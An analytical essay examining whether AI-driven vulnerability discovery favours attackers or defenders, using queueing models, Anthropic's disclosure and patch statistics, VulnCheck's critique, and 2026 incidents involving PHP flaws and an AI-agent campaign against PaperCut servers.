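They also discuss an objection by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, so defensive searching barely reduces the attackers' supply. The model gives the same result when effort is low. If the attacker and defender each find 10 flaws, the defender's work leaves the attacker with only one fewer.

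AI may weaken this objection, because people who use similar models may find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that highly optimised tools might increase this overlap, and in their model more overlap favours the defender. The PHP flaws of October 2026 are consistent with this, since three groups reported problems in the same code within six weeks.

A bigger problem is that the model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. If both sides found all 100 flaws but defenders repaired only half of them before attackers could use them, attackers would still have 50 to use. There would then be no turning point at which more searching by both sides helped the defender.

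### Using up the old flaws

Optimists argue that any one version of a program has a limited number of flaws, so once its developers have searched it with a good model and repaired what they found, an attacker with the same model should find little. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defenders would clearly have the advantage if they could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. Anthropic expects a dangerous period, followed by much more secure software.

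The best reply is that software keeps changing. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) point out that even security fixes can introduce flaws. They also cite the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones.

The number of flaws a team can find also depends on the model it uses. Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A team that had repaired everything the older model could find would still have had many flaws left for the newer one to find. If each new model exposes more flaws, defenders need early access to each one, and they need to finish repairs before attackers can find the same flaws.

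### Slow patching

Pessimists think repair is the real limit. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model it as a queue in which flaws wait for a team that repairs them one at a time. On average, the time from joining the queue to being patched is:

Average delay = 1 ÷ (repairs the team can make per month − flaws arriving per month)

A team that can make 100 repairs a month and receives 90 flaws a month repairs each flaw, on average, about three days after it arrives. If 10% more arrive, or 99 a month, the delay grows tenfold to about a month. At 100 or more, the queue grows without limit. A burst of AI-found flaws could therefore overload a team even if its programmers made no more mistakes than before.

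Each attacker who uses an unpatched flaw may attract others. In one version of the model, the average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the team's spare repair capacity (the difference in brackets above). Otherwise, a few flaws stay unpatched for so long, and attract so many attacks, that the average is infinite.

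Cosandal and colleagues also give an example in which AI speeds up attack and defence by the same factor and the defenders lose. Some invented numbers illustrate one way this can happen. Each active attacker attracts three more a month while two leave, so attackers grow at a rate of 1. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 1.5. If AI doubles recruitment and discovery but not departures, attackers grow at 6 − 2 = 4 and defenders discover flaws at 3. If departures also doubled, attackers would grow at 2 and defenders would stay ahead, so the outcome depends on which rates AI increases.

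Real attackers eventually run out of targets or lose interest, and a second version of the model accounts for fading interest. Defenders may also discourage attacks, but only if they can work faster. According to *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), an exploit may not be worth pursuing if the defender will probably find the flaw first or repair the damage soon afterwards.

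### What happened to Claude's findings

Anthropic publishes the best available figures on how far AI-found flaws get towards repair. They cover flaws Claude models found in open-source software between November 1, 2025 and November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
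| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside firm's review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The figures therefore aren't successive stages of a single process. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reports went through them. Some of the difference must be duplicates or flaws that others had already reported, but Anthropic says it also lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed.

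Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. That rate should rise, because many of the reports are recent. By VulnCheck's counts, reported findings in Anthropic's public ledger more than doubled between early September and November. In May, maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch severe flaws, though some had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

The reports went to 680 projects, which on average had received more than seven each and released fewer than one patch each. The dashboard doesn't measure how many users have installed the patches.

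### Why VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes

The press article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gave a much lower number. It reported VulnCheck's finding that only 217 vulnerabilities had been fixed, which it put at less than 0.5% of the total. The correct figure is 0.57% of the 37,966 candidates. Either percentage makes maintainers look slower than they are, because nobody had yet told them about most of the candidates.

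VulnCheck counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch. According to Poireault, VulnCheck divided the ledger's 7,349 entries into 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn, 193 not yet reported, 4,866 "disclosed" and 217 "fixed".

The last two groups total 5,083, only four fewer than the 5,087 findings that Anthropic says it has reported, so the other 412 patched flaws are probably still marked "disclosed".

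Anthropic doesn't explain why, but its publication rules may be the reason. The ledger hides a project's name until the disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch, to give users time to update. In September, Garrity could match the 202 entries then marked "fixed" to 113 projects, which would make sense if entries are marked "fixed" only once their details are public. VulnCheck suspects that a software bug inflates the number marked "disclosed", which could also explain the gap.

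The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck says that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November, but the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629. Repairs are continuing, though more slowly than discoveries.

VulnCheck also treats the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but Anthropic's glossary defines a "duplicate" as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. Garrity earlier counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence of rediscovery. VulnCheck is right that delay makes rediscovery more likely, and attackers could find the waiting flaws too.

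### Companies that repair their own code

Software companies have moved faster than the open-source projects. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than it had fixed in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

These companies control when updates go out and pay people to repair the code. A volunteer maintainer may have to understand a stranger's report, write a patch and arrange a release in their spare time. Anthropic gives the same explanation for how its Claude Security customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

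The two companies' totals aren't directly comparable, because Firefox is one product and Microsoft sells many. A browser can update itself for most people, but many organisations test Microsoft's updates before installing them, so 1,400 fixes in a month is a lot of work for them. Microsoft's total also doesn't show that it has caught up with its backlog of bugs from Mythos Preview.

### How many flaws attackers use

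More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

A steady share of a much larger total means more exploited flaws. About 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400, while the same share of 2025's total would be under 700. Some of the increase may come from better detection of attacks, and attackers may yet exploit more of the 2026 flaws. But the figures don't support the idea that AI is mostly adding flaws attackers have no use for, because the share would then have fallen.

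Two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic were exploited, whereas a rate of 1.4% would mean about six. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the findings are of little use to attackers, but we would also expect it if defenders had found and repaired dangerous flaws before attackers learned of them. With numbers this small, chance could explain much of the difference.

### When attacks on PHP began

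The flaws in PHP, which runs on an estimated 70% of websites, became the year's best-known test of emergency patching. PHP released the fixes on October 21. Reports disagree about whether attacks started before that, partly because they describe different events:

- On October 17, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, gives the same date for the first attempts.
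- On October 20, a decoy server run by the security firm OffSeq received a request that looked like an attack, about 16 hours before the patch. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) counts attempts from nine internet addresses in the first two days.
- Mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, Arghire reports.
- By October 26, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass break-ins, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

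The earliest known attempt was on October 17, and the first confirmed successes came later. OffSeq's decoys can't show whether an attack would have worked, because nobody can break into them this way. Some of the early requests may also have come from researchers testing the flaws.

The October 17 attempt came three days before the flaws' identifiers leaked, so the leak can't explain it. Someone may have misused confidential information or found the flaws independently. The attempt somewhat supports Chainguard's claim that attackers were already using the flaws. The PHP Foundation's reply that it had found no working public exploit could also be true, because an attacker may keep an exploit private and an attempt may fail.

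Whittaker (2026) concludes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the world largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Website owners took drastic precautions. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to Irei (2026), who asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted.

It is hard to tell how much the emergency response helped. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated PHP versions, and attackers don't seem to have broken into those in large numbers either, at least by late October. The flaws may have been harder to exploit on real websites than people feared. A fair assessment would compare break-ins on servers patched at once with those on similar servers patched late.

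### The PaperCut campaign

Attackers were much more successful against PaperCut's print management software. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* reports that on August 31, 2026, an attacker who probably speaks Russian used AI to develop and run exploits for two flaws in the company's products. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents and compromised 440 installations in 48 countries, breaking into 11 organisations in 26 seconds at the campaign's fastest point.

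*AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) gives a lower number because it counts organisations, some of which must have had more than one server. Nearly half the servers had ties to education, according to *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* (Ticong, 2026).

The sources disagree about whether faster patching could have helped. *Hackers Use Hundreds of AI Agents to Exploit PaperCut Zero-Days* (Ahmed, 2026) calls the flaws "zero-days", which usually implies that no patch was available. Cosandal and colleagues call them "recently disclosed" and say that the attacker achieved the first real break-in in under four hours. Even if a patch existed, an organisation that took the usual two weeks to install it would have been too late.

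The campaign shows that one attacker with AI can hit hundreds of organisations very quickly, but not how much AI contributed. Criminals were breaking into thousands of servers with ordinary automated programs long before language models existed. The larger change is probably in the time and skill needed to produce a working exploit for a new flaw.

### Where rating and repair tools could help

Outside firms had reviewed about 1,900 of Claude's findings by late May and 6,376 by early November, an average of roughly 190 a week between those dates. At that rate, the remaining 31,590 would take about three years even if Claude found nothing else. A rating tool can put the most serious candidates first, though it can't do the reviewing.

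Automated rating could also save maintainers' time. According to the announcement of curl's new reporting policy on daniel.haxx.se, the blog of its lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg, over 90% of submissions in recent years could quickly be judged less than High severity. A tool that recognised these reliably would handle most of the queue, but if it rated a serious flaw too low, the flaw could become public.

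Old ratings need checking as well. Whittaker reports that researchers found the PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they went unfixed. Two years later, another team built working exploits with AI's help. Whenever a much stronger model comes out, a project could use it to recheck rejected and postponed reports.

AI can already write patches faster than people can review them, so more patches won't by themselves clear the review bottleneck. Mierczuk and colleagues found that models often left part of a difficult flaw in place. Reviewers would save more time with tools that try variants of the attack and compare the program's ordinary behaviour before and after the patch, because fewer bad patches would reach them.

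Anthropic plans to give maintainers less time to fix the flaws it reports before it publishes the details. For reports sent from January 1, 2027, it plans to cut the limit from 90 days to 30 for flaws rated Critical or High and to 45 for others. If a patch comes out sooner, it plans to publish the details then. For flaws already under attack, the target is seven days. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for extensions, and Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports.

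Under this policy, a severity rating can change a deadline by 15 days. If the average repair still takes two weeks, 30 days looks like enough time to fix one flaw, but a volunteer with 20 flaws is much less likely to meet the deadline. Anthropic says it will include a suggested patch where it can. It will also generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, which gives users more time to install the patch.

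InfoQ describes operators spending the day of the PHP release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. An AI agent with access to a company's systems could check whether the company runs PHP, test the update on a copy of the website and confirm that the update had worked. The agent would need broad access to do this, so an attacker who took control of it could do a lot of damage.

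In Cosandal and colleagues' model, the rule for dividing a fixed amount of effort between discovery and repair is to make the discovery rate equal to the spare repair capacity. On the dashboard's figures, discovery is far ahead of repair, so defenders would probably gain more from extra reviewers and maintainers than from another round of scanning.

### Patching advice and who is left exposed

US civilian agencies have two weeks to patch flaws that are under attack, but most companies decide for themselves how fast to patch them. Anthropic advises developers to release security fixes sooner, make updates easier to install and keep reminding users who run versions with known flaws to update. It advises network defenders to test and deploy patches faster.

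NIST and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommend safer default settings, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and detailed logs. These protections reduce the damage when a patch is late or doesn't exist yet, as may have been the case with PaperCut. A company that skips testing to install a patch quickly may break something important.

Many organisations do not follow this advice. Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

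Murphy and Stone argue that such organisations have been safer than their defences alone would have made them, because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. A rational criminal would not attempt an attack that costs $5,000 in expert time and brings in $1,000 on average. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the same organisation becomes worth attacking, even though it hasn't changed anything.

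The prediction could fail if attackers run short of something that AI doesn't supply. Breaking into 440 servers doesn't by itself earn money, and criminals may still need people to negotiate ransoms and move the proceeds. Police can also trace and arrest the criminals. But the PaperCut victims fit the argument fairly well, since schools and colleges often have small security teams and old software. Murphy and Stone expect most neglected organisations to spend more on defence only after an attack does serious damage.
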